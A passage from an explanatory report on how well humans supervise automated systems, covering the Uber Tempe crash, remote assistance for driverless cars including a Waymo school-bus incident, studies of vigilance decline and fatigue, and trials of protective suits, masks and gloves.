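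The Tempe operator had little reason to feel that looking away was dangerous. On an earlier lap that evening, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same section of road, and nothing had happened. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while in autonomous mode. The test car hit something in only two of them, and in one of those the operator had swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car.

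Tempe is an extreme case because the operator had largely stopped watching. Someone who kept their eyes on the road would have followed events better, though the tablet still would not have shown them that the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. The NTSB regards the operator's prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. We cannot tell from one crash whether she would have watched her phone in an ordinary car, but 18 other operators also broke the phone rule, which suggests the problem was not limited to her.

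### When a driverless car asks a question

Several companies now run cars with nobody in the driver's seat. If the software cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from a remote assistant, who sees information from the car and usually gives advice instead of steering. As with flagged picks in warehouses, the assistant does not have to watch for errors, and has more time to answer if the car is stopped.

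In February 2026 US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven refused to say how often assistants intervene. Average one-way delays in sending information ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 seconds. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had an average delay of 0.15 seconds for assistants in the United States and 0.25 seconds for those abroad, who make up half of its remote workforce.

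These delays hardly matter when a car is stationary, but they matter more in an emergency. If the 0.25-second delay applied in both directions, it would have used up about a fifth of the 2.6 seconds available after the curve in Tempe, not counting the time the assistant would need to think. The companies say that their cars handle urgent hazards without remote help.

The NTSB reports that a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote assistant became involved after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

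Stopping to wait for help can also cause harm. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked traffic because the traffic lights had gone out, as Lung and Carlson report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (2026).

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

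Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another vehicle passed, the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Nobody was hit. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB had not yet determined the cause.

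This was a wrong correction, because the car had correctly stopped and the remote assistant's answer led it to move. The car had already handled detection, and the assistant had no trouble entering a reply, so the failure was in diagnosis. The question combined whether the vehicle was a school bus with whether its signals were on, so a "No" does not show which one the assistant got wrong. It also does not show whether the assistant had a clear view.

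An assistant in any doubt should have answered "Yes", because a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, while a wrong "Yes" would only have delayed an empty car until the bus moved on. But if most such questions concern buses with their signals off, the prevalence effect may make assistants too ready to answer "No". Testing this would require the figures that the companies have declined to release.

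Waymo told Markey that its software can reject an assistant's suggestion. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on that assurance. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such a check fails. A more basic problem is that a car requests help when its software is uncertain, so it may have little basis for overruling the answer.

It doesn't seem especially likely that the assistant had no US driving licence or received outdated information over a slow connection, though the office also raises these possibilities. Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff, and this assistant was in Michigan. The bus's signals stayed on throughout, so a delay of a fraction of a second should not have changed the answer.

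Most of the earlier incidents apparently had a different cause, a software fault that Waymo reported to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, in December 2025 (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). Cars stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off too early because the software determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour and finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. The software did not flag these errors, whereas in the January incident the car sent a request for help.

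Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses each week, that none of the incidents had involved a collision, and that the company was confident its cars did better than human drivers. CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, also reported at least two dozen violations in Austin, at least four of them after the software update. In the January incident, five human drivers also passed the bus.

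In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had been adequate for 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the software update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which cites the regulator's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Another update to the driving software would not necessarily prevent incidents that follow a remote assistant's answer, so it matters how many of the later incidents did.

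### Which missed people seem to matter

Supervisors can also report errors for engineers to fix, but they first have to judge that an error is worth reporting. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, studied how people judge software that self-driving trains would use to detect people near the tracks.

Each of three experiments had 33 participants, who viewed 48 sequences of ten images. Red highlights marked the people the software had supposedly detected. Müller made the highlights by hand, which allowed her to plant errors. Participants saw each highlighted image beside the original and rated the software from 0 to 100. An introductory video explained that the software only detected people and could not judge whether they were in danger.

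In the first experiment, sequences without errors had an average rating of 95. The average fell to 66 when the software missed people who were relatively hard to see, and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. The missed person's position made an even larger difference. The table gives the average ratings by position when the missed people were relatively hard to see.

| Position of the missed person | Under 40 m away | 40 to 80 m | Over 80 m |
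|---|---|---|---|
| Where the train would hit them | 36 | 57 | 62 |
| Outside the train's path | 69 | 77 | 82 |

Participants judged the danger as well as the detection, despite the instructions. This makes sense when deciding whether to stop a train, but it is less useful for finding faults in a detector, because software that misses a crouching worker beside the track may also miss one on it.

On this basis, the Tempe software's early mistakes would have seemed minor. For the first four seconds, it placed the pedestrian outside the car's path, and a reviewer might have seen little harm in classifying her as a vehicle. But because of those errors, the software lacked the history it needed to predict that she would enter the car's lane.

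People were also more forgiving of brief errors. In the first experiment, ratings averaged 69 when the software missed a person in two of the ten images, and between 55 and 58 when it missed them in three or more. Ratings did not differ significantly between misses lasting three images and those lasting all ten. Missing the only person in view usually lowered ratings more than missing one of several.

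The second experiment included false alarms, such as a highlight on an empty safety vest. Sequences with false alarms scored 79, compared with 65 for those with misses. When Müller compared just the errors outside the train's path, only misses close to the train scored lower than false alarms. Participants tolerated false alarms, whereas Uber was concerned about them, but the participants did not experience unnecessary emergency braking.

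In the third experiment, adding a false alarm to a sequence that already contained a miss lowered the rating by only 6 points, from about 71 to 65. In the second experiment, a false alarm alone lowered the rating by 16 points compared with a perfect sequence. The groups were different, so the comparison is approximate, but it suggests that people may be less concerned by a second kind of error once they have noticed the first.

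Ratings also depended on how Müller asked for them. In the first experiment, when the software missed people in plain sight, participants rated the whole sequence 54 but its individual images 69 on average. A company that asks supervisors to judge single frames may therefore hear fewer complaints than one that asks about the whole event.

Participants rated the software in a quiet room, without having to stop a train, so the experiments do not show how many misses a working supervisor would catch. They do suggest that supervisors given only a general request to report errors would report too few involving people who were far away or off the track. Telling participants what the software could and could not do did not prevent this bias. Supervisors might report more of these errors if they were asked to report every missed person, wherever that person was, and someone else judged the danger.

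## Tired operators: what time on task and lost sleep do to checking

Investigators found no evidence that the Tempe operator was tired, but many people who check machines are. Their fatigue may come from watching for long periods, hard mental work, lost sleep or night shifts, or physical labour. One shift can combine all four, but they affect people differently. For example, a break that revives someone after an hour at a screen won't make up for a lost night's sleep.

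According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's weights, long periods of watching and lost sleep mainly impair people's ability to notice an error and enter the fix, while four hours of demanding mental work affects the steps of correction more evenly. Physical work probably impairs entering the fix most, because tired arms and hands are slow and clumsy.

Most of the evidence comes from simple tests at a screen. Only one of the main experiments used a robot arm, and only one put people in protective clothing. Those people did not wear gloves during the mental tests.

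### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more German submarines the longer they watched, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews in mind. His experiments, published in 1948, began the laboratory study of this decline, known as the vigilance decrement.

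*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test, in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once every hundred steps. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break.

Shalev calls the decline after the first half-hour drastic. The review chapter puts it at about 10%, followed by a slower fall over the rest of the two hours. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss usually came within 15 minutes. A loss of this size is moderate, but it still matters. In the earlier example of a robot that makes 20 silent errors, if the person noticed 40% of them instead of 50%, about 12 would go uncorrected instead of 10.

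A half-hour break restored performance completely. Participants who were waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but they improved sharply after the caller rang at one hour and urged them to try harder. Others watched a second display on which an aircraft would enter a "danger zone" after an hour. Mackworth had told them to be on high alert at that point, but this made no difference. A review of the field, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), concludes from his work that interruptions help and that urging people to pay attention doesn't. That seems likely, although the phone call both interrupted participants and urged them to try harder.

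A robot's supervisor may hold up better than Mackworth's participants because some robot errors stay visible longer. A skipped step was over in a moment, whereas a blade in a gripper may stay in view for several seconds, and a misplaced box stays where it is until somebody moves it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline during a watch if the signals last. People also miss fewer signals when the signals stay visible longer, up to about four seconds. This helps only if the supervisor looks up while the error is still visible.

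### Why people fade

Psychologists have proposed many explanations for the decrement, and three bear most directly on checking a robot.

One theory is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources. This would explain why performance declines faster when events come quickly, and why it can decline within minutes when the watch is very demanding.

Another explanation is **underload**, in which the task is too dull to hold attention and the mind wanders. In some experiments with 6 to 36 sources to watch, people's performance declined little or not at all over several hours, though they missed many signals throughout. Underload also fits the phone call better, since a message can recapture wandering attention but is unlikely to restore a depleted supply. But in another experiment, people who had to watch three displays at once got worse from the first signal onwards,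 which looks more like overload. Jumping spiders also detect fewer targets as a watch goes on, which is hard to explain by mind-wandering.

The remaining explanation is a **shifting criterion**, in which people still see the signals but become more reluctant to report them. On this view, newcomers to an experiment expect too many signals and report fewer as they learn how rare signals are. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1978 analysis of 30 studies that found strong support for this explanation. The change is much like the prevalence effect developing within a single session. An experienced supervisor who already knows that the robot seldom fails might therefore show little decline, but only because they start work with the strict criterion that a newcomer takes half an hour to reach.

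The explanations call for different remedies. Better lighting should help people whose sensitivity has fallen, while people whose criterion has shifted may need to know how much harm a miss can do. Neither remedy would help much if the person has stopped looking.

### Telling the explanations apart

Researchers hoped to settle the question with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (k). In a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, sensitivity fell during the watch in most of them, with a moderate to large average effect size of 0.73. But Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that some of these declines could instead be shifts in the criterion.

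Their argument concerns tasks in which people rarely raise false alarms. Under the formulas given earlier, a worker with a d′ of 4 and a criterion of 3 misses 16% of errors and raises about one false alarm per 1,000 correct items. If the criterion rises to 3.5, misses increase to 31% and false alarms fall to about 0.2 per 1,000. A researcher could easily measure the rise in misses, but not a fall from one false alarm to none. The result would look like a loss of sensitivity, although d′ had not changed.

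Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. A worker with a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 1 catches 84% of errors and wrongly queries 16% of correct items. If this worker stops looking for a fifth of the time, both figures fall by a fifth, to 67% and 13%. Calculated from these new rates, d′ is 1.6 and the criterion is 1.1. The worker therefore appears less sensitive and more cautious, even though only their attention changed.

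Recent studies therefore vary the strength of the signal and fit a curve to the share of signals people detect at each strength. A stricter criterion moves the curve sideways, lower sensitivity makes it flatter, and lapses, in which people miss even obvious signals, lower its ceiling. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found evidence of all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a large set of existing data and found that lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

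The dispute isn't settled, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover every case. But lapses deserve more attention in robot supervision than they have usually had. If people miss errors because they have stopped looking, showing them a clearer picture on the same screen won't be enough.

### Watching for a single failure

Mackworth's pointer skipped every 100 seconds on average, whereas a good robot might make one silent error in a shift. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested how people handle such rare failures, using a flight simulation in which the automation failed only once.

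One group tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored the engines at the same time. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual watching task. The first group was worse at catching the single failure of the automation than at catching engine faults when they controlled the system manually.

Molloy and Parasuraman ran 30-minute sessions. In the group with three jobs and the group with the simple task, more people caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes than in the last 10. The people who only monitored the engines did equally well early and late.

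So time on task affected people when the work was very simple or when other tasks competed for attention, but not when they had one fairly complex thing to watch. An earlier experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had similar results. After about 20 minutes, people who were also doing other tasks caught far fewer failures if the automation's reliability had been constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently either way. For someone supervising a robot, other duties may therefore matter more than the length of the watch. Uber added to those duties by giving one operator the jobs of two.

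A first failure can surprise a person only once, so each participant in a single-failure experiment contributes one yes-or-no result. The test is therefore realistic but coarse, and it cannot show how an individual's performance changes during a session.

Later studies support this pattern, finding that people get worse over time at cyber-intrusion detection, semiautomated train operation and industrial process control. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) first identified patterns of brain activity that accompanied fading vigilance in 13 students. They then found similar patterns in ten professional air traffic controllers who spent 45 minutes supervising a mostly automated simulation. This suggests that professionals' vigilance fades too, although brain activity alone doesn't show that they missed any failures. Sebastiani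 and colleagues also note that operators who have lost track of what is happening may detect a problem but fail to understand it, so long periods of monitoring can impair diagnosis as well as detection.

### Mental fatigue and a helpful robot

In 2021, researchers at Texas A&M University reported an experiment with mentally tired people and a real robot arm. Eight men and eight women, all engineering students, used a joystick to guide the arm along an S-shaped path as it polished a metal plate. With low assistance, the person steered throughout and the robot only limited how hard it pressed. With high assistance, the robot also took over at the corners, and a blue box on the screen showed when the robot was in control.

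Everyone came for two sessions and spent an hour on a tiring memory test before one of them. In the test, a dot jumped around a grid every two seconds, and they had to press a key whenever it returned to its position from two jumps earlier. In each session, they polished ten times at each level of assistance, for a little over a minute each time. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Rested | Tired | Low assistance | High assistance |
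|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated fatigue, from 1 to 7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Speed, in cm per second | 1.435 | 1.421 | 1.388 | 1.468 |
| Situation awareness score | 20.5 | 17.4 | 19.6 | 18.3 |

The memory test tired people, but it slowed their polishing by only 1%, or less than a second per run, and did not significantly affect how closely they followed the path. The robot's help had a much larger effect, increasing speed by 6% and reducing the average distance from the path from 0.8 to 0.4 cm.

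Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The researchers measured it with a questionnaire in which people rated how well they understood the task, how much attention they had available and how much attention the task demanded. The score is the sum of the first two ratings minus the third. The researchers conclude that more robot help lowered situation awareness, but the overall scores support this only weakly, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. There is firmer evidence that high assistance lowered one part of the score, the attention people felt they had available, which fell from 11.3 to 10.1. Fatigue mainly affected how much attention people felt the task demanded, which rose from 6.2 to 8.3.

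People were less engaged when the robot helped more, and they found the task more demanding when they were tired. We don't know whether they would have missed more errors, because the researchers planted none. The questionnaire measures how aware people feel, and someone who has missed an error may still feel well informed.

The small effect of fatigue on polishing isn't very reassuring either. The researchers suspect that polishing was so much easier than the memory test that people began to recover while doing it, and heart-rate measurements gave some support for this. Real supervisors may not get the same chance to recover, because they don't usually finish the tiring part of their work before they start checking.

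Reviews of similar work leave it unclear whether a robot's help offsets the effects of fatigue. *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration* cites several studies in which people grew more tired with time on task and the human-robot team performed worse as a result. A robot might make the work easier, but *Understanding Workers’ Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration* found mixed results on whether working with one reduces mental load.

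### Short nights and heavy work

The best evidence on lost sleep combined with physical labour comes from a simulated wildfire deployment. *Fatigue in Emergency Services Operations* (Ferguson, Smith and colleagues, 2016) describes how 88 Australian volunteer firefighters worked three 12-hour day shifts of dragging, raking and hose-carrying. Between shifts, some could sleep eight hours a night and others only four. Some worked at 18–20°C and others at 33–35°C. They took mental tests in their own firefighting clothing, without gloves.

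The most sensitive measure was the psychomotor vigilance task, a reaction-time test in which a person presses a button as fast as possible each time a signal appears, at unpredictable intervals. Researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. The table shows how the firefighters' average reaction-speed score changed from the start to the last session of the deployment, and then after a full night's sleep. A minus sign means they became slower.

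| Group | People | Change by the last session | Change after recovery sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours in bed, cool | 29 | −0.26 | +0.13 |
| Eight hours in bed, hot | 20 | +0.08 | +0.14 |
| Four hours in bed, cool | 26 | −0.43 | +0.35 |
| Four hours in bed, hot | 13 | −0.63 | +0.54 |

Both groups with short nights slowed down, and one full night's sleep restored more than four-fifths of the speed they had lost. The effect of physical work is much less clear. Everybody did the same heavy tasks, yet the rested group slowed in the cool and not in the heat. Heat is unlikely to have helped, so some other difference between the groups was probably responsible. Among people short of sleep, the hot group slowed more than the cool one, but the difference could be due to chance. A sealed suit that traps body heat could be much harder on the wearer than a warm room.

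The firefighters' scores on a memory test and a test of tracking a moving target hardly changed. This fits the idea that lost sleep harms people's ability to wait and notice more than their ability to work out an answer. But the tracking test lasted only a minute and the memory test had a maximum score of three, so neither could have detected a small decline. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm, since the rested groups were faster on a colour-naming test at the end of the deployment than at the start. Ten other people withdrew before the end, and if they were the most exhausted, the results understate the effect.

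Ferguson and colleagues also asked the firefighters to rate their own fatigue. The ratings rose clearly over the deployment, but they explained only a small part of the differences in reaction time. An employer who asks workers whether they feel fit to continue will therefore miss some who have slowed down.

### Tired people searching for something

Visual search is closer to spotting a blade among rags than pressing a button when a light comes on, but the results are less consistent. *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* (Grady, Cox and colleagues, 2022) cites one study in which sleep-deprived people searched more slowly and less accurately, and two in which they were only slower. Slowness alone matters mainly when the robot keeps moving. The paper also cites a study in which radiologists made worse diagnoses after a night shift than after a day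 shift.

Grady and colleagues asked 374 students how energetic they felt, then had them play a game in which they searched luggage for prohibited items. Students who felt less energetic found fewer items, but energy explained only slightly more than 1% of the variation in accuracy. About half the bags contained an item, so the study doesn't show how tiredness affects a search for something rare.

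*Effects of Occupational Fatigue on Cognitive Performance of Staff* (Fan and Smith, 2020) tested 19 employees of a British train company, including drivers, engineers and managers, before and after work on the first and last days of a four-day working week. In each session, they had to find a given letter among 60, twelve times. Average accuracy on the first day was 98% both before and after work. On the last day it fell from 94% before work to 90% after, or less than half an extra mistake per person.

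The employees whose fatigue ratings rose most during the day were less accurate afterwards than the others. This evidence is weak because there were so few people, and the first day's result is significant only under a lenient test for harm that ignores any benefit. Still, it suggests that an ordinary working day can affect search even without lost sleep.

### How widely people differ

On the first day, some of the rail staff reported no increase in fatigue, while at least one gave a rating nine times as high after work as before. Older employees tended to report larger increases. Grady and colleagues describe a similar spread among fighter pilots kept awake for 37 hours. One showed no effect, while others got much worse.

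In the luggage game, low energy was associated with lower accuracy among the less conscientious half of the students but not among the more conscientious half, though this difference was only just statistically significant. Darr compared 68 students on two simulated jobs, monitoring and inspection, and found that personality and mental ability may predict vigilance in one task and not in another. A questionnaire that picks out good luggage screeners may therefore be no use for choosing people to watch robots.

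Averages also hide the most important cases. Suppose nine workers notice 80% of silent errors all day and a tenth falls from 80% to 20% by evening. The group average drops only from 80% to 74%. If each person watches a separate robot, the other nine can't catch the four in five errors that the tenth now misses.

### What breaks, motivation and variety can restore

Breaks are the best-supported remedy, at least for fatigue from watching. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, and much shorter pauses may be enough. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. Pauses this short would suit a robot cell if the robot also stopped or someone else took over the watch.

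Feedback on hits and false alarms also helps. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019), a review of ways to keep people alert, reports that the benefit often lasted after the feedback stopped. A supervisor who misses silent errors seldom gets such feedback.

The evidence on motivation is mixed. Mackworth's phone message helped, but his warning about the danger zone didn't. Wartime radar operators had very strong motives and still missed submarines. Wanting to do well probably helps people make a short effort but can't sustain their attention for hours.

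Task variety is promising if operators alternate between tasks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when the system adjusted which tasks it did and which it left to them. Monitoring improved whether these changes followed a model or depended on the person's own performance. Giving operators more to watch is riskier. Darr found that the more complex task may have reduced the decline over time, but people also seemed to detect fewer signals in it, so a supervisor's performance could be steady all day but poor.

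Al-Shargie and colleagues also looked at drugs, music, video games and weak electrical stimulation of the brain, and found contradictory results across the field. Some studies found that the stimulant modafinil kept pilots alert during long periods without sleep, but stimulants can have side effects, and few employers could reasonably require workers to take them.

No study has shown that any of these measures makes up for lost sleep in someone checking a robot. The firefighters recovered most of their reaction speed after a night's sleep, but nobody tested whether they also got better at finding mistakes.

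### The missing full-shift study

None of the studies cited here measures how well people correct AI perception errors throughout a full shift. The firefighters worked 12-hour days but had no machine to check. The rail staff took tests only before and after work. Plus One's crew chiefs do correct perception errors, day and night, but the company hasn't published how their accuracy changes with the hour.

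The rarity of errors makes such a study expensive. Suppose researchers want to know whether the share of planted errors that people notice falls from p₁ in the first hour to p₂ in the last. For the usual 5% risk of a false finding and 80% chance of detecting a real change, the number of errors needed in each of those hours is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 70% to 60%, n is about 350. If each worker faces three planted errors an hour, the researchers need about 120 shifts, and more if some workers are consistently better than others. Planting 30 an hour would reduce this to about 12 shifts, but errors that frequent would probably keep workers more alert than they are in their normal jobs.

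## Protective suits, masks and gloves: Army, hospital and firefighting trials

Protective equipment can cause even a rested worker to miss a robot's error or correct it too late. Masks narrow the wearer's view, gloves make fingers clumsy, and sealed suits trap body heat.

Most of the evidence comes from US military trials, mainly in the 1980s and early 1990s, of suits that protect against chemical attack. The full suit is a charcoal-lined jacket and trousers, rubber overboots and gloves, and a mask with a hood. Participants watched for lights, decoded messages, pressed buttons and aimed dummy missiles, but none supervised a robot. They usually had something to respond to every minute or two, so the results apply to people who expect something to happen. People waiting for a rare error would probably do worse.

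### How equipment interferes with a correction

Taylor and Orlansky (1991), in *The Effects of Wearing Protective Chemical Warfare Combat Clothing on Human Performance*, trace the losses in performance to five main causes: heat, reduced dexterity, restricted vision, difficulty hearing and speaking, and the effort of breathing through a filter.

Restricted vision mainly makes errors harder to detect. The mask blocks part of the scene, and its lenses can fog up on the inside in hot conditions. Gloves mainly make it harder to enter the correction, which is the last step.

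Speech matters when one person spots an error and another has to act on it. *Stinger Team Performance During Engagement Operations in a Chemical Environment* (Johnson and Silver, 1992) describes a missile trial in which soldiers standing side by side still had trouble communicating. The mask distorted the speaker's voice. The hood wasn't to blame, since the soldiers had no trouble hearing unmasked staff. They used hand signals instead, which a worker with both hands in a glovebox can't easily do. The same distortion might also affect voice controls.

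The effects on diagnosis are less obvious. *Modeling Warfighter Physical and Cognitive Performance while Wearing CB Protective Equipment* (Brunyé, Mahoney and Kramer, 2012) describes experiments in which soldiers alternated hard physical work with mental tests, wearing masks that were easier or harder to breathe through on different days. As breathing resistance rose, the soldiers got worse at switching between rules and at holding back a habitual response. In a separate experiment, 24 soldiers wore the outer suit without a mask or gloves, and less breathable fabric led to worse performance on four of five tests.

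Overruling a robot that has been right all day also means resisting the habit of agreeing with it, so a worker who is short of breath may be slower to accept that the robot is wrong. This is only an inference, because the soldiers were responding to symbols on a screen.

Brunyé and colleagues found that most earlier research had compared the full suit with ordinary clothing, so it couldn't show which part caused the harm. Their own model assumes that the parts' effects are independent, although they think this is probably wrong. It is almost certainly wrong for someone correcting a moving robot, because each delay leaves less time for the next step. If a mask makes the worker notice the blade half a second late, the worker has half a second less to find the stop button with gloved fingers.

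### Lights at the edge of the view

Kobrick and Sleeper (1985), in *Effects of Wearing NBC Protective Clothing in the Heat*, measured how quickly men noticed lights in different parts of their field of view. Each man faced the centre of a dome with 32 small lights in rings 12, 38, 64 and 90 degrees from the centre. The lights came on one at a time, 5 to 25 seconds apart, and he pressed a hand-held button when he saw one. Of the 24 men who started, 16 completed all four test days, and the analysis covers only those 16.

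| Test day | Clothing | Temperature | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Uniform | 21°C | 1.75 s |
| Second | Full suit | 13°C | 2.19 s |
| Third | Uniform | 21°C | 1.59 s |
| Fourth | Full suit | 33°C | 2.22 s |

The suit added about half a second, or roughly 30%, to the average for the two days in uniform. In the Tempe crash, half a second would have used up a fifth to a quarter of the time in which an attentive driver could still have stopped.

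The averages also include missed lights, because the researchers recorded a time of five seconds whenever a man didn't respond within that limit. If the men responded to the lights they saw as quickly in the suit as in uniform, missing about one more light in six would explain the whole increase. The averages alone don't show whether the men were slower or missed more lights. The difference matters for a robot's supervisor, because a late response to a stopped robot loses a little output, while a miss leaves the error uncorrected.

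The suit slowed responses least for lights near the centre. After three and five hours in the suit on the cool day, the men took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the innermost ring and 3.3 seconds for the outermost. At the same hours on the first day in uniform, they took about 1.1 and 2.7 seconds. Brunyé and colleagues found a similar effect with 13 soldiers, who were worse at telling targets apart in the outer part of their view when a mask narrowed it.

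The men had to keep facing the centre, whereas a worker can turn their head, which should help if they know where to look. But a silent error gives them no reason to turn, so a masked worker beside a robot may not notice a fault at the far end of the bench.

### Heat takes hours to show its effect

*Effect of Heat and Chemical Protective Clothing on Cognitive Performance* (Fine and Kobrick, 1985) reports on 20 men in what appears to be the same experiment. After two weeks of training, the men worked seven hours on each of the four days. In every other hour they received 25 radio messages. They had to decode these or use them to calculate corrections for artillery fire, and ignore the few meant for somebody else. The rest of the time they plotted targets on a map.

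The researchers chose 13°C for the cool day because they calculated that a man in the suit would then be about as warm as a man in uniform at 21°C. The results from that day therefore show the effect of the clothing with little extra heat. Errors rose at first on two of the three message tasks, but by the seventh hour they were back to normal or close to it. Some men complained of cold hands, so the suit may not have caused all of this small loss.

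On the hot day, by contrast, the men coped well at first, then got markedly worse after four or five hours. By the seventh hour, their error rates on the message tasks were 17 to 23 percentage points higher than in uniform, and nearly all the extra errors were omissions. In the sixth hour they plotted an average of 10.7 targets, compared with 17.6 in the suit on the cool day and 19 and 23 on the two days in uniform. They plotted those targets about as accurately as usual.

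Two of the 20 men had to leave the hot chamber early for medical reasons, and the researchers scored everything they missed as an omission. If both were absent for the whole seventh hour, their absence alone could have added up to 10 percentage points to the group's error rate. Scoring the group this way is fair because an absent supervisor can't correct errors, but the men who stayed did better than the overall figures suggest.

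Fine and Kobrick did not test the men in uniform on a hot day because they had previously found that men in uniform could do the same tasks at 41°C without performing any worse. If that holds, 33°C was harmful only because the suit stopped the men's sweat from evaporating. The hot day always came last, so tiredness at the end of the week may also have contributed.

The light test seems to contradict this, because average response times in the suit were almost the same on the hot and cool days. But the men took that test only after one, three and five hours. Kobrick and Sleeper saw no progressive effect over the day, but their hourly figures suggest that heat was beginning to slow the men. In the first and third hours, they responded slightly faster on the hot day than on the cool one. By the fifth hour they were slower, at 2.42 seconds compared with 2.17. Heat may therefore have started to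 impair both kinds of task at about the same time. Nobody tested the men's response to lights in the seventh hour, when the message errors peaked.

A short trial of a suit could easily miss such a delayed effect. A supervisor who has worked well for three hours in a hot suit may be unreliable two hours later, probably by leaving errors uncorrected rather than by making strange changes.

The men in this experiment were sitting down, and Taylor and Orlansky warn that physical work in a suit can sometimes reduce performance within an hour. They cite an estimate that a rectal temperature of 39.2°C carries a 25% risk of heat exhaustion. In many longer field trials, whole crews became ineffective because individual members dropped out. If a robot needs a suited supervisor, the employer also needs a replacement supervisor ready.

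Firefighting gear may have similar effects, but the simulated wildfire deployment is weak evidence for this. The extra slowing in the heat could be due to chance, and the firefighters' clothing wasn't sealed.

Air temperature also understates the heat inside a sealed suit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method treats heat as impairing a worker's performance from 33°C, but a suited person may be under serious strain in a cooler room, especially during physical work.

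### Gloved hands and close buttons

Kelly, Englund and colleagues at a US Navy laboratory tested the suit without the heat. In *The Effects of 12 Hours of MOPP IV Gear on Cognitive Performance*, 24 Marines sat in a room at about 21°C for two 12-hour days, one in the full suit and one in uniform. They took computer tests throughout both days. On the suit day, they removed the mask, hood and gloves for a 45-minute lunch.

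| Test | Measure | Uniform | Full suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a signal on the screen | Average time | 392 ms | 438 ms |
| Choose among four buttons | Average time | 662 ms | 724 ms |
| Choose among four buttons | Correct | 89.6% | 80.5% |
| Watch for particular letters and numbers | Correct | 83.4% | 77.2% |
| Logic questions | Number answered in three minutes | 36.6 | 32.2 |
| Logic questions | Correct | 91.6% | 92.1% |

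Most of these losses appeared in the first hour, so the suit itself probably caused them, rather than the length of time it was worn.

When the Marines wore gloves for the four-button test, their wrong presses nearly doubled, from an average of 57 to 109, while missed responses rose only from 1.8 to 2.7. The buttons formed a tight square, and the glove's wide, floppy fingertip could press two at once. The Marines' fastest responses were faster in gloves, perhaps because some were accidental presses, a quarter of which would be right by chance. On the logic test, where the buttons were further apart, gloves slowed responses but did not reduce accuracy. Kelly and colleagues advise designers to avoid closely spaced buttons and to allow more time.

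These wrong presses can raise the rate of wrong corrections. In the earlier warehouse-style example, a person spoiled about 10 correct picks by answering needless queries wrongly. If gloves doubled the rate of wrong answers, the person would spoil about 20.

Rauch and Tharion (1987), in *The Effects of Wearing the Chemical Protective Mask and Gloves*, tested the two items separately and together by having 15 volunteers write the answers to simple sums for two minutes. Gloves alone reduced the number of sums completed by 8%, and gloves with a mask by 10%. The mask alone made no significant difference, and accuracy never changed. An earlier study by the Navy laboratory also found that a mask alone slowed responses only slightly, from 237 to 252 milliseconds, without reducing accuracy. Gloves seem to be a bigger problem than masks for someone working at a desk or screen.

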